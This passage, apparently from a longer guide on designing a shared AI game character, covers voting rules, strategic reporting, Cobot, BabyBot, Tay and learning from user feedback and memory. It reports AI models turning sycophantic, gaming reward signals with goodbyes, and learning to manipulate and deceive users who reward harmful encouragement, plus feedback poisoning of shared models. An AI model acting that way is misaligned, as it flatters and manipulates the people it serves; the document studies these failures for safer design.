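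The step that treats the gambles as equal is also the easiest to dispute. One coin gives rooms to both Ana and Ben or to neither, so they always end up equal. The other coin always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who cares about equality can reasonably prefer the first coin and reject the second premise for gambles. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to expected utility theory as a guide to overall value. Suppose Dana and Emeka want the last bed equally. The sum is the same whether the innkeeper gives it to Dana or tosses a coin, but most people would think the coin toss fairer.

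The theorem, like the formula that Yang and colleagues used, doesn't specify the weights. If the innkeeper counted Ana's scores double, the duel would beat the song contest by 42 to 41. Equal weights are the natural choice among equals, but they still assume that everyone's scores are on comparable scales. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, so Ana's numbers should mean that she would accept the song contest in exchange for an even chance of a duel or a quiet evening. Few players think about such gambles when they type a 7. Even if they did, critics doubt that numbers derived from attitudes to risk measure how well someone's evening goes.

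### When users predict different things

Harsanyi's result requires everyone to have the same beliefs about what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies what an agent should do when people's beliefs differ. In its example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

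If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead promises the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the promise. Fixed weights can't produce this policy, because the colour changes nobody's liking for cake. The weights have to move with the evidence:

weight of person *j* = *wⱼ* × *Pⱼ*(observations so far)

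Here *wⱼ* is the person's starting weight, and *Pⱼ* is the probability they first gave to what the agent has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times the other person's, and she gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell proved that any policy that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off must shift its weights this way. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

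The result is a poor guide for the innkeeper. Whatever the colour, the promise produces satisfaction worth 30, while splitting would have produced 40. Both people expect to gain only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. If the innkeeper weighted people's wishes by how accurate their predictions were, anyone who understood the game poorly would lose influence over the months, and that would usually be newcomers such as Emeka. Critch and Russell also assume that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs and seeks an agreed policy in advance, and they note that people must still be willing to honour the deal after the bets are settled. The innkeeper could reasonably hold the stakes of a bet that Ana and Ben have made openly, but it shouldn't turn their ordinary disagreements into bets.

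### Strategic reporting and its remedies

Ana's false score is an example of a general problem. In an assistance game, a machine acts for a person whose goals it must infer, often from what the person does. When there is only one person, both sides gain from clear signals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people, each of whom can gain by pulling the machine's estimate towards their own wishes. The paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which covers any method that chooses among three or more outcomes without using chance. Every such method either lets one person decide the outcome or sometimes rewards strategic behaviour, so no such scoring rule would let the innkeeper avoid both problems.

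In a simulation, two people each showed a machine a path across a small grid, and the machine inferred one set of goals from both paths. The second person did best by showing the path they actually preferred when the two people's goals were similar, but a misleading path served them better when the goals differed.

To discourage tactical voting, Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from choices whose consequences people have to live with. Suppose three players vote on three events, with ties broken at random. One player values the events at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one has voted for her second choice and the other for her third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice guarantees 0.4. Now suppose each player must first spend an evening at the event they vote for. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83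 to her and a tactical vote 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better by voting honestly.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up later that year, calculated that this change cuts the share of possible preferences open to tactical voting from a third to a ninth, a larger improvement than the earlier paper had given. However, people may have to lose a lot by lying before they have reason to be honest. In the paper's grid simulation, the strategic person had reason to be honest once their own path mattered to them more than 100 times as much as the machine's later behaviour. The paper also discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users. In less than a day, pranksters had taught it racist remarks by giving it extreme examples, at no loss to themselves.

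At the inn, attendance is a choice of this kind. If Ana turns up to every song contest and stays to the end, her score of 1 is hard to believe. The innkeeper could learn this by keeping a separate model of each user, as Cobot did in its text world. Attendance is harder to fake than a score, but it is imperfect evidence, since Dana may sit through duels only because her friends are there.

Some methods remove the incentive to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. A random dictatorship draws one person by lot and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report matters only if the liar is drawn, and then it hurts the liar. Tonight this method would give a 60% chance of the duel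 and 20% for each alternative, with an average total of 30.4, compared with 34 for the song contest. Voting by issues splits a decision into separate questions and counts only which side each person takes on each, so exaggerating has no effect. But it also ignores how much Dana dreads the duel, which the scores took into account.

When people disagree about an amount, such as how loud the music should be, the innkeeper can use the median. If the players want volumes of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the median is 5. It stays at 5 if the player who wants 9 asks for 10, whereas the average would rise. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies a median to each feature of people's estimated preferences, and finds that this makes training a model on their feedback approximately resistant to strategic misreporting. The innkeeper can't use a median to choose between a duel, a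 song contest and a quiet evening, because those options don't lie along one scale.

### The rule a model uses when nobody chooses one

Unless the studio sets a rule, the language model will choose between users in a way the studio didn't decide. Developers usually train models on people's comparisons of two responses, and the training has to reconcile their judgments when they disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot in the loss function" (the loss function is the quantity that training minimises).

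Halpern and colleagues find that the standard method, given complete data and a reward model free to assign any score, follows a voting rule called the Borda count. It ranks each response by the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. At the inn, a Borda count gives each player's favourite 2 points, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0. The duel and the song contest get 6 points each, and the quiet evening gets 3.

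Borda counts are sensitive to near-duplicate options. Suppose Ben gets the innkeeper to list "a duel with swords" and "a duel with staves" separately, and everyone slightly prefers swords. With four options worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the sword duel scores 11 and the song contest 8, even though nobody's opinion of duels has changed. An innkeeper that writes its own list should merge near-duplicates before asking for rankings.

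In Du's tests, the models showed no stable rule of any kind, so we can't assume that a trained model will run a Borda count when Ana and Ben disagree. With randomly generated ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total in 95.5% of the cases where it made a choice; with ratings from real film viewers, it did so in 56%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 44% and 27%. Repeating an identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling the models they could choose a method did not make them agree with one another.

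But when Du told the models to apply one of the two rules, they picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so the studio should choose the rule itself. It can also let ordinary code do the arithmetic, because a player who loses but would have won on a rerun has good reason to suspect favouritism.

### A million people and one character

Twitch Plays Pokémon showed how much the choice of rule matters. In February 2014, an anonymous Australian programmer connected a streaming channel's chat room to the game *Pokémon Red*, so that anyone could control the game's hero by typing commands such as "up", "down" or "start". More than a million people took part, up to 121,000 at once.

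At first, the program passed commands to the game one after another. This resembled a random dictatorship that drew a new dictator for every step and gave better odds to people who typed more. It worked well enough on open ground. Beside a ledge, a single "down" made the hero jump off and lose the crowd's progress, so some stretches took hours. If one command in twenty is a stray or malicious "down", the chance of twenty safe steps in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At one in ten, it is about 12%.

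Six days in, with the crowd stuck on a puzzle, the programmer introduced voting. The program counted commands for about 30 seconds and carried out the most popular one, so a small group of saboteurs could no longer ruin a sequence. Many players hated voting and protested by choosing "start9", which opened and closed the menu nine times. The programmer then let the crowd choose between the two modes, requiring a supermajority to switch to voting and a simple majority to switch back. The players finished the game on 1 March, after more than 16 days.

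It is hard to say how much of this success was due to voting, because the players were also learning to coordinate through diagrams and outside forums. Still, voting suits tasks where one person's mistake can undo everyone's work, while immediate commands suit play where mishaps are part of the fun. The crowd also accidentally released a dozen of its Pokémon in one day, permanently deleting them. A shared character should require more than one person's command before it does anything irreversible.

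### When one person can say no

A vote can impose something on one player that no amount of fun for the others would justify. Tabletop role-playing groups, who improvise a story together, have developed safety tools to prevent this. Before play, they agree on "lines", subjects that must not appear, and "veils", subjects that may come up but only off-stage. During play they may also use the X-card, devised by the game designer John Stavropoulos. Anyone can tap the card, without explaining why, and the group then changes or drops whatever is happening in the story.

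A veto makes sense here because only the person affected knows what a scene does to them, and having to justify an objection in public could be worse than the scene. The others lose little, since a story can go in many other directions. At the inn, Dana could whisper that she wants no drownings, and the innkeeper would change the ghost story without mentioning her. A private signal matters more at a public inn than at a table of friends, because a stranger like Emeka would hesitate to tap a card in front of everybody.

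Users should be able to veto content but not the choice of event, such as whether the innkeeper tells a story. Otherwise Ben could object to every story until he got his quiet. If he can veto only the ghost, the innkeeper can tell a story about smugglers instead.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a more general form of protection, which is to maximise the total while limiting the harm to any one person. Suppose the innkeeper rules out any event that somebody scores below 3. This removes the duel, and the song contest wins. Ana's lie now hurts her, because her score of 1 would also rule out the song contest and leave only the quiet evening. But Emeka prefers the quiet evening, and he could get it by reporting a score of 1 for the song contest. A floor based on reported scores therefore lets anyone willing to exaggerate veto an event, so the studio should base the floor on something it can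 observe, such as whether a player would be unable to take part.

### Matching the rule to the decision

For small, frequent choices, such as the next song, a vote or a random draw is enough. Players understand both immediately, and a bad song choice lasts only a few minutes. The draw is better if the same friends win every vote.

The highest total works well for quantities that the game can measure on one scale. If two queues form at the bar, the innkeeper can serve them in the order that keeps total waiting time lowest, without asking anyone how they feel. The worst-off rule is better for things that determine whether someone can take part at all, such as when an event starts or how fast the innkeeper tells a story. If the story is too fast for Emeka to follow, he is left out, which is worse than Ben being bored by a slightly slow one. For a whole evening's entertainment, where some people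 care much more than others, the product is probably the best default. It protects people with low scores without letting one of them decide everything, and it tolerates differences in how people use the scale. The scale should start at 1, because a single zero would make an option's product zero and so act as a veto.

### Fairness over many evenings

Unlike a judge who sees each dispute once, a persistent character can make up for tonight's decision next week. Suppose the inn's singer is away, leaving only the duel and the quiet evening. A vote or the highest total would choose the duel every night, and Dana and Emeka would never score more than 1. On a single night, the product rule would choose the quiet evening, by 1,600 to 1,000. Over ten nights, the innkeeper can instead apply the same rule to the players' accumulated scores, and the best plan is then five duels and five quiet evenings.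 Ana, Ben and Chidi average 7 a night, and Dana and Emeka average 3.

Another approach gives each person an equal share of control. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) considers three people who repeatedly choose between two options, two of whom want one option while the third wants the other. With equal shares, the group takes the majority's option two thirds of the time. Maximising the total benefit would mean always taking that option, and minimising inequality would mean taking it half the time.

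A compromise is sometimes kinder than taking turns. With the singer back, giving each player one evening in five would produce three duels, a song contest and a quiet evening. Emeka's scores would total 11 and Dana's 17, while five song contests would give them 15 and 45. The innkeeper should therefore look for an option that most people can enjoy before it starts a rota, and use the rota for things that nobody can share, like the last bed.

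Either method needs a record of past decisions, which the studio should keep in the game's database and show to the players. The record should hold what happened and who was there rather than how disappointed players say they were, because players who know that disappointment earns them priority have a reason to exaggerate it. It should count only evenings that a player attended. If Emeka starts at zero beside regulars with months of points, the product rule will treat him as badly deprived and favour him for weeks, so he should start at the group's average. The studio must also assign each share to a person rather than an account, or someone with duplicate accounts will collect several turns. Old entries should lapse, since a bed that Dana missed in March is a weak reason to turn Emeka away in December.

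## Letting users shape the character over time

A record of past evenings helps the innkeeper share out turns, but players will also want to change the innkeeper itself. Ana laughs at its insults and asks for more, Dana wants it to be gentler, and Ben tries to teach it a rude song. If the innkeeper learns from all of them, what one player teaches it can affect every other player, so the studio has to decide who may change the character and how much.

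### Cobot's five months of training

LambdaMOO is a text world that Pavel Curtis founded at the Xerox PARC research centre in 1990. Its users built it as a large mansion, and many had known one another for years. In September 1999 a program called Cobot logged in as an ordinary user and settled in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how Cobot first became popular by keeping statistics on who talked to, hugged or poked whom. Users could ask who behaved most like them or where they ranked among a friend's playmates. After this service began, the share of the room's events directed at Cobot rose from about 3 in 1,000 to more than 50 in 1,000.

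Until then, Cobot had mostly responded to people. The researchers wanted it to take the initiative, but doubted they could write rules by hand for when a remark would be welcome. So they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and punishments, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, propose sports or politics as a topic, or quote a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*. It could take a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation and use it to start a "roll call", a local word game in which people sign up to a phrase they agree with. It could also comment on the mood of the room or introduce two people it had never seen interact.

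Anyone could train Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". Cobot also treated some ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as feedback, but gave them less weight. The software credited all feedback to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had chosen last. A user who punished it for a silly answer to a question could therefore discourage an unrelated roll call.

The decision that matters most for a shared character was to learn a separate value function for each user from that user's feedback alone, rather than a single one from everyone's feedback. A value function estimates how much reward each action will bring in a given situation. Cobot acted on a mixture of what it had learned about the people present.

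The researchers gave three reasons. People's tastes differ, so Cobot needed to know who was in the room. Feedback was also scarce, and a program learns faster from it when it doesn't have to track whether each of some 250 people is present. Cobot had to learn quickly because users who saw no effect would stop training it. Finally, the researchers expected a few people to do most of the training and did not want them to control Cobot's behaviour towards everyone.

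This expectation was correct. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports that the training ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Cobot took 63,123 actions unprompted, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, labelled User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

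User M liked roll calls, and the policy that Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. For User S, another frequent trainer, the policy chose comments on the room's mood 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. The policies for most users stayed close to random because those users had given so little feedback. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when M arrived and back when M left.

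Suppose the innkeeper also has nine possible actions and averages the policies of the players present. Ana has taught it to tell her ghost stories 99% of the time, and the other four players have taught it nothing. With all five in the room, it tells a ghost story 29% of the time, and after Ana leaves, 11%. If it had learned from one pool of feedback, most of it Ana's, it would keep telling ghost stories to people who never asked for them. Learning from each player separately still leaves Ana some advantage, because she is there every night and players who give no feedback count as indifferent, when they may just not have bothered to complain.

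### Why average reward misled

Researchers usually judge reinforcement learning by whether the average reward rises, but Cobot's average reward fell even as it learned what M and S wanted. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty and grew tired of features they had once enjoyed. Users whose tastes stayed the same also gave less feedback, both positive and negative, once Cobot behaved as they wished. A studio that tracked only praise could therefore conclude that its innkeeper was getting worse and undo changes that players liked.

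The researchers instead compared what Cobot had learned with what each trainer had rewarded. For M, the two rankings of the nine actions agreed almost perfectly. This is good evidence that Cobot learned M's preferences, but the comparison didn't measure whether anyone else enjoyed the extra roll calls.

Some preferences depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had been too many of them. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in the Living Room. So the innkeeper should be slow to apply in public what a player has taught it in a whisper.

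### Side effects and controls

Cobot's statistics changed how people treated one another. Users competed to rank higher on its list of favourite playmates, and one was delighted to overtake a member of the research team. Another saw a friend's ranking and told the friend, perhaps in jest, that they couldn't play together as much because the affection was one-sided. People also questioned Cobot aloud so often that the room filled with text.

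The researchers limited how often Cobot could act unprompted and had it whisper its answers unless the user asked for a public one. Users could opt out of the statistics. Anyone could stop Cobot from speaking aloud for a random length of time, though this silenced it for the whole room. Its owners and a chosen group of regulars could tell it to ignore a particular player. The researchers thought these controls were the minimum necessary, but the last one gave those regulars the power to decide whom Cobot would answer, even though separate learning limited their influence over what it did.

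### BabyBot's upbringing on Twitch

Cobot's users could only change how often it performed actions the researchers had already written. In *It Takes a Village*, Seering, Luria and colleagues (2020) let a community supply a bot's vocabulary. They ran BabyBot for three weeks in summer 2019 on one channel of the live-streaming site Twitch. The channel's host usually played games for 10 to 30 viewers at a time, most of whom knew one another. Over ten sessions, 46 people posted 5,716 messages, but only 18 of them addressed the bot. BabyBot posted 1,154 messages, about half of them unprompted.

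The bot "grew up" from baby to toddler, adolescent and teenager. As a baby it gurgled and asked viewers to feed it, hold it or sing to it. From the toddler stage onwards, it also built phrases with a Markov chain, which picks each word from those that followed the preceding words in past text. This text was the channel's own chat, so viewers could recognise their contributions and were often proud of them.

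One member became notorious for teaching the bot bad habits, including violence and a love of vodka. When the bot posted "some vodka thinking", the member who had been trying to teach it about vodka said they were proud. Others tried to repair the damage. Three people told the bot off after it posted a phrase about hitting, and members also scolded anyone who lied in answer to its questions.

But BabyBot had no equivalent of Cobot's "punish" command. The software fed chat messages into the Markov chain, so "don't hit things!" probably gave the bot one more sentence containing the word "hit". Viewers also competed to influence its taste in food, but nobody worked out that a fixed rule made it prefer foods with more syllables. They had less control over the bot than they thought. At the inn, the studio should tell players which of their reactions change the innkeeper. Seering and colleagues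 suggest letting established members formally rebuke a bot, which could then ask what it had done wrong. The answer would also teach newcomers the community's norms.

Midway through the trial, members discussed whether the name BabyBot still suited the bot, held a quick poll and renamed it PeteBot. Those watching at the time made the decision and told the others when they arrived. Soon afterwards, a regular bought the bot a $5 channel subscription like the one most regulars had.

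Luria, Seering and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Chatbots as Community-Owned Agents*, trace this sense of shared ownership to members having helped create the bot, their feeling responsible for how it turned out, and the bot sometimes seeming to recognise them individually. One viewer, whom the others teased as the channel's "mother", was thrilled when the bot announced that she was nobody's mom. Luria and colleagues warn that a company's control over a commercial bot and its data could make shared ownership an illusion. If the game studio invites players to name the innkeeper, it should be willing to keep the name they choose, and it should hold the poll open for a week so that people who are offline the evening it opens can vote.

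### Whether the community mattered more than the technology

Seering and colleagues contrast BabyBot with Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. When Tay launched in March, Fortune (2016) reported that it would get smarter the more people talked to it and would tailor its speech to individuals. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay soon went from repeating users' offensive remarks to producing its own. It quotes Microsoft's explanation that some users had made "a coordinated effort" to abuse the bot. Seering and colleagues argue that bots like Tay failed mainly because of a flawed premise rather than poor technology. They say that few parents would want all of Twitter to raise their child, and that a bot does better in a community with established relationships and good values.

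BabyBot's trial is consistent with this claim but can't establish it, because the two bots differed in much more than their communities. BabyBot's researchers kept any message containing a banned word out of the bot's vocabulary. They reviewed the list of banned words throughout and could add or remove messages by hand. One of them also watched the bot whenever it was running, ready to shut it down, but never had to.

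Nobody posted anything particularly racist, sexist or homophobic during the three weeks, so the safeguards faced no serious test. This supports the choice of community, since its members gave the bot little that was harmful to learn. The community's small size also made the safeguards workable. Viewers posted about three messages a minute, which one person can read, whereas no small team could have checked everything people sent to Tay.

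Tay's design also made abuse easier. Neowin reported that users could tell it to repeat their words, so one person could make it post something hateful. This would be a bad feature in a friendly community too, because friendly communities also have pranksters, such as the person who taught BabyBot about vodka.

The evidence so far shows that a good community can help, but not that it matters more than the technology. BabyBot ran in only one community, which the researchers chose partly because it was friendly. They propose trying it somewhere with more conflict. A fair test would put the same bot, with the same safeguards, into several communities.

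An innkeeper is also harder to protect in this way. Strangers can walk into the common room, and the regulars will change over the years. BabyBot built its phrases only from words that viewers had typed, while a language model has learned a lot of offensive language before any player talks to it. Members of a close community may also agree on something that outsiders would find unfair. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), a volunteer moderator liked the idea of letting communities correct a shared model for detecting hate speech, but worried that some would deliberately submit false corrections.

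### Learning from millions of reactions

Large companies now train models on feedback from far more people than Cobot or BabyBot interacted with. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people gave to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of its messages received one. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety.

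A live test compared two weights for the hearts, with at least a million prompts for each version. The lower weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. The biggest gains came in emotional uses such as role-play and companionship, which makes the method tempting for anyone who runs a character. But the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often, because people often give a heart to a friendly farewell. With the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye on every turn.

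The model that predicted hearts also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since people seldom reward a refusal. The innkeeper would face the same problem with Chidi's parcel. Ben would reward the innkeeper for handing it over, while Chidi and Dana, who would be worse off, are not there to punish the innkeeper.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting this behaviour. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and the company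 trusted their response. Approval was misleading in both cases, since users seemed to like this model despite its flattery, while their approval of Cobot fell when it was learning well.

Pooled feedback also lets individual users affect strangers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user's votes can change how a model trained on feedback behaves towards everyone.

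Separate learning for each user, as with Cobot, would contain this kind of damage, but the character could still learn to behave harmfully with the particular users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs, the models learned to recognise them and encourage them, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

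The simulation doesn't measure how common such users are in real life. But an innkeeper that learns separately about each player could easily learn what influences Chidi. If he rewards it every time it starts one more story at ten o'clock, it will learn to keep him playing past the time he said he had to leave.

### Learning from what people say next

Most players never press a feedback button, but they do reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on those replies. After the user responds, the method shows the model that response and asks how likely each word of its earlier answer would have been if it had known what was coming:

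*Aᵢ* = log [ π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*) ]

Here *x* is the conversation up to the answer, *yᵢ* is the answer's *i*-th word (strictly, a token), *o* is the user's next message and π is the probability the model gives the word. Both probabilities also depend on the words before *yᵢ*. Training makes a word more likely when *Aᵢ* is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose the model gave "Hey" a probability of 0.30 and opened an email with it, and the user then asked for a more formal version. If the probability falls to 0.03 once the model has seen this request, *Aᵢ* is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and the model will use "Hey" less. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training barely changes the model.

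Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. The trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. In another test, they reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. However, they acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to corrupt the model.

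At the inn, the next message may also come from a different user. If the innkeeper tells Ana a ghost story and Ben types "enough", the method would treat Ben's complaint as feedback on an answer meant for Ana. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that also learns from ordinary conversation but takes each user's long-term history into account, which should help keep Ana's tastes separate from Ben's.

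A newer version of Cobot's separate value functions leaves the main language model unchanged and trains a small component for each user. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) finds that updating only this component is workable for people with long histories and takes less computation. People with short histories may do better if the system also updates some parts that all users share. Updating both came within about one point of retraining the whole personalisation system. This creates a dilemma for the studio. Emeka has said very little, so he has the most to gain from shared learning, but the shared parts could also pass Ana's habits on to him. *COPE* (2026) handles scarce feedback by combining a learned summary of each user with the model's evaluation of its own answers. This avoids passing on Ana's tastes, but a model's high rating of its own answer is weak evidence that Emeka liked it.

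The effect of personal learning is also easy to overestimate. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days, some with personalisation and some without. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated contact rather than from personalisation. If Dana warms to the innkeeper over a month, she may just be getting used to it. To find out, the studio would need to compare her with players whose innkeeper does not learn.

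### What players can change at the inn

The studio can settle whose feedback counts by using its table of who decides what. It also needs to decide how fast each kind of change takes effect and how to undo it.

| What changes | Whose feedback counts | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the innkeeper treats one player | That player's | At once | The player resets it |
| Its manner in the common room | All regular visitors', counted once each | Weekly, after staff review | Staff restore last week's settings |
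| Its name and the inn's traditions | Everyone's, in an open poll | When the poll closes | Another poll |
| Privacy, deliveries and other fixed limits | Nobody's | Never through feedback | Not needed |

Counting people rather than clicks keeps a few heavy users from controlling how the character changes. If Ana rewards the innkeeper's insults 60 times and the other four players each punish them once, a simple tally gives the insults a score of +56. If each person counts once, four of the five are against them. Counting only regular visitors makes it harder to swing the result with new accounts, but it also excludes newcomers like Emeka for a while. His feedback should therefore change his own settings from his first evening.

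Changes to the shared character should be slow because they affect every player. Tay learned in public within hours, which left Microsoft little time to notice what was happening. *T-POP* (2025) shows how a system can keep serving people with its existing version while it processes feedback in the background, and then freeze the result. The innkeeper could work the same way between weekly updates. A long delay may discourage players from giving feedback, as Cobot's researchers feared, so the studio should announce what it has changed and why.

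Restricting what the character can learn is probably the strongest safeguard. Cobot chose from nine fairly harmless actions, so the worst User M could teach it was to start too many roll calls. BabyBot, which had an open vocabulary, needed a filter and a human monitor. The studio could write several versions of the innkeeper's manner, from gentle to very rude, and let feedback choose among them. Staff would then have to approve Ben's song before the innkeeper could sing it to anyone else. The rules on parcels and private memory should stay in ordinary software, where users' praise can't change them.

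How easily the studio can undo a change depends on where the change is stored. Staff can delete a note or reset one player's settings without affecting anyone else, much as BabyBot's researchers could remove a single message. A change to the language model itself is harder to separate, so the usual remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the whole model. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, it first changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

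When staff switch a character off, it also has to stay off. Microsoft took Tay offline after its first failure but accidentally released it again during testing on 30 March 2016, and it began posting about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The studio should therefore keep test versions of the innkeeper away from the live game. It should also store each player's settings separately from the shared ones, so that Dana keeps the gentler greeting she asked for when staff remove something Ben taught the innkeeper.

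## Deciding what the character remembers and whom it tells

Besides settings, the innkeeper's memory store holds what players have done at the inn and what they have told the innkeeper. Most of this would not interest anyone else, but some would hurt a player if it reached the wrong person. The studio has to make choices when the software writes a note, when it retrieves one, when the innkeeper speaks, and when somebody wants to change or remove a note.

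### What to write down

Game events are the easiest memories to keep accurately, because the game's own server produces them. *"네가 한 일을 알고 있다"...넥슨, 이용자 행동 기억하는 'AI NPC' 개발* (곽, 27 October 2026) describes Live Memory, a system that the South Korean games company Nexon has built around such events. It turns a player's actions, such as strengthening a weapon, joining a party or killing a boss, into a graph that connects each event to its time, its place and related events. Nexon builds the graph with fixed rules instead of calling a language model for every event, to lower costs and lose less information. A blacksmith can congratulate a returning player on killing a boss with a weapon the blacksmith strengthened yesterday, or suggest that thirteen upgrades are enough.

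Nexon estimated that storing the memories of a million players in an existing commercial graph database would take about 430 terabytes and cost 41.2 billion won a year. Its own database, FastGraph, would need 8.2 terabytes and about 830 million won a year, or about 830 won per player. The company attributes the saving to compression and a better storage layout. These are projections for a very large game, and a small studio could probably keep a plain table of events very cheaply.

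Conversation is harder to record because the game logs no event when Dana mentions her sister's illness. A language model has to write the note, and it may get the facts wrong or keep too much. Nexon will face this problem too, since its next goal is a character that remembers conversations and emotions.

The studio can limit what the innkeeper remembers by deciding what each kind of note is for. The innkeeper can be kind to Dana with only the note "Dana has had a hard month, so ask how she is". It doesn't need her sister's diagnosis, and the sister never agreed to have it recorded.

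The purpose also matters to the person who supplied the information. Creative Bloq's *Atelico AI Engine for Unreal Engine, Godot and Unity gives game NPCs memories* describes a demonstration in which a shopkeeper remembers that a player offered more for a sword the day before, and raises the price. Most players would accept this as haggling. They would probably feel differently if the innkeeper charged Dana more for a room because she had told it she hated sleeping outdoors.

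### Information carries the norms of its setting

Whether the character should share a note depends on more than whether the note is public or private. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an account of privacy called contextual integrity. As *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, passing on information is appropriate when it matches the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it. The sender, the recipient and the person the information concerns all matter. For example, the personnel department may properly learn of an employee's medical appointment, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from ten to eleven.

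On this account, a secret remains private even after a few people know it. If Dana has told Chidi something in confidence, the innkeeper still shouldn't tell Ana.

The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norms. Gupta and colleagues built 265 workplace scenarios and marked which people could legitimately see each fact. IT specialists who checked a sample agreed with those markings in 80.6% of cases. If informed people disagree this often, the innkeeper shouldn't try to work out the norm from Dana's tone of voice months later. The software should record the setting when she speaks, repeat what she said only to the people who heard it then, and let her change that default.

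Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, show how such labels can work in software. Their system has a private tier, which only the originating user can draw on, and a shared tier. Every note carries a permanent record of when it arose, which user contributed it, which AI agents helped to create it and which resources, such as databases, they consulted. A write policy decides what to keep and in which tier, and can remove names on the way. A read policy then filters what an agent sees, starting from this set:

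*M*(*u*, *a*, *t*) = { *m* : *A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*) }

An agent can use a note to serve a user only if the user may now consult every agent that contributed to the note, and the agent serving the user may now access every resource used to make it. Because the rule refers to current permissions, withdrawing someone's access also cuts them off from old notes that depended on it.

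In a simulation where half of the users' questions overlapped, sharing notes reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61%, while average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another, Rezazadeh and colleagues granted and then withdrew permissions, and at each stage users reached only what they were allowed to. The researchers warn that a language model can still occasionally breach a policy.

This formula would do little for Dana. The inn has one agent and everybody may talk to it, so every shared note passes both conditions for every player. Only the private tier protects her, and two tiers are too few for something she has told Ana and Chidi together. The innkeeper needs a list of people on each note and a simpler rule:

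*H* ⊆ *L*(*m*)

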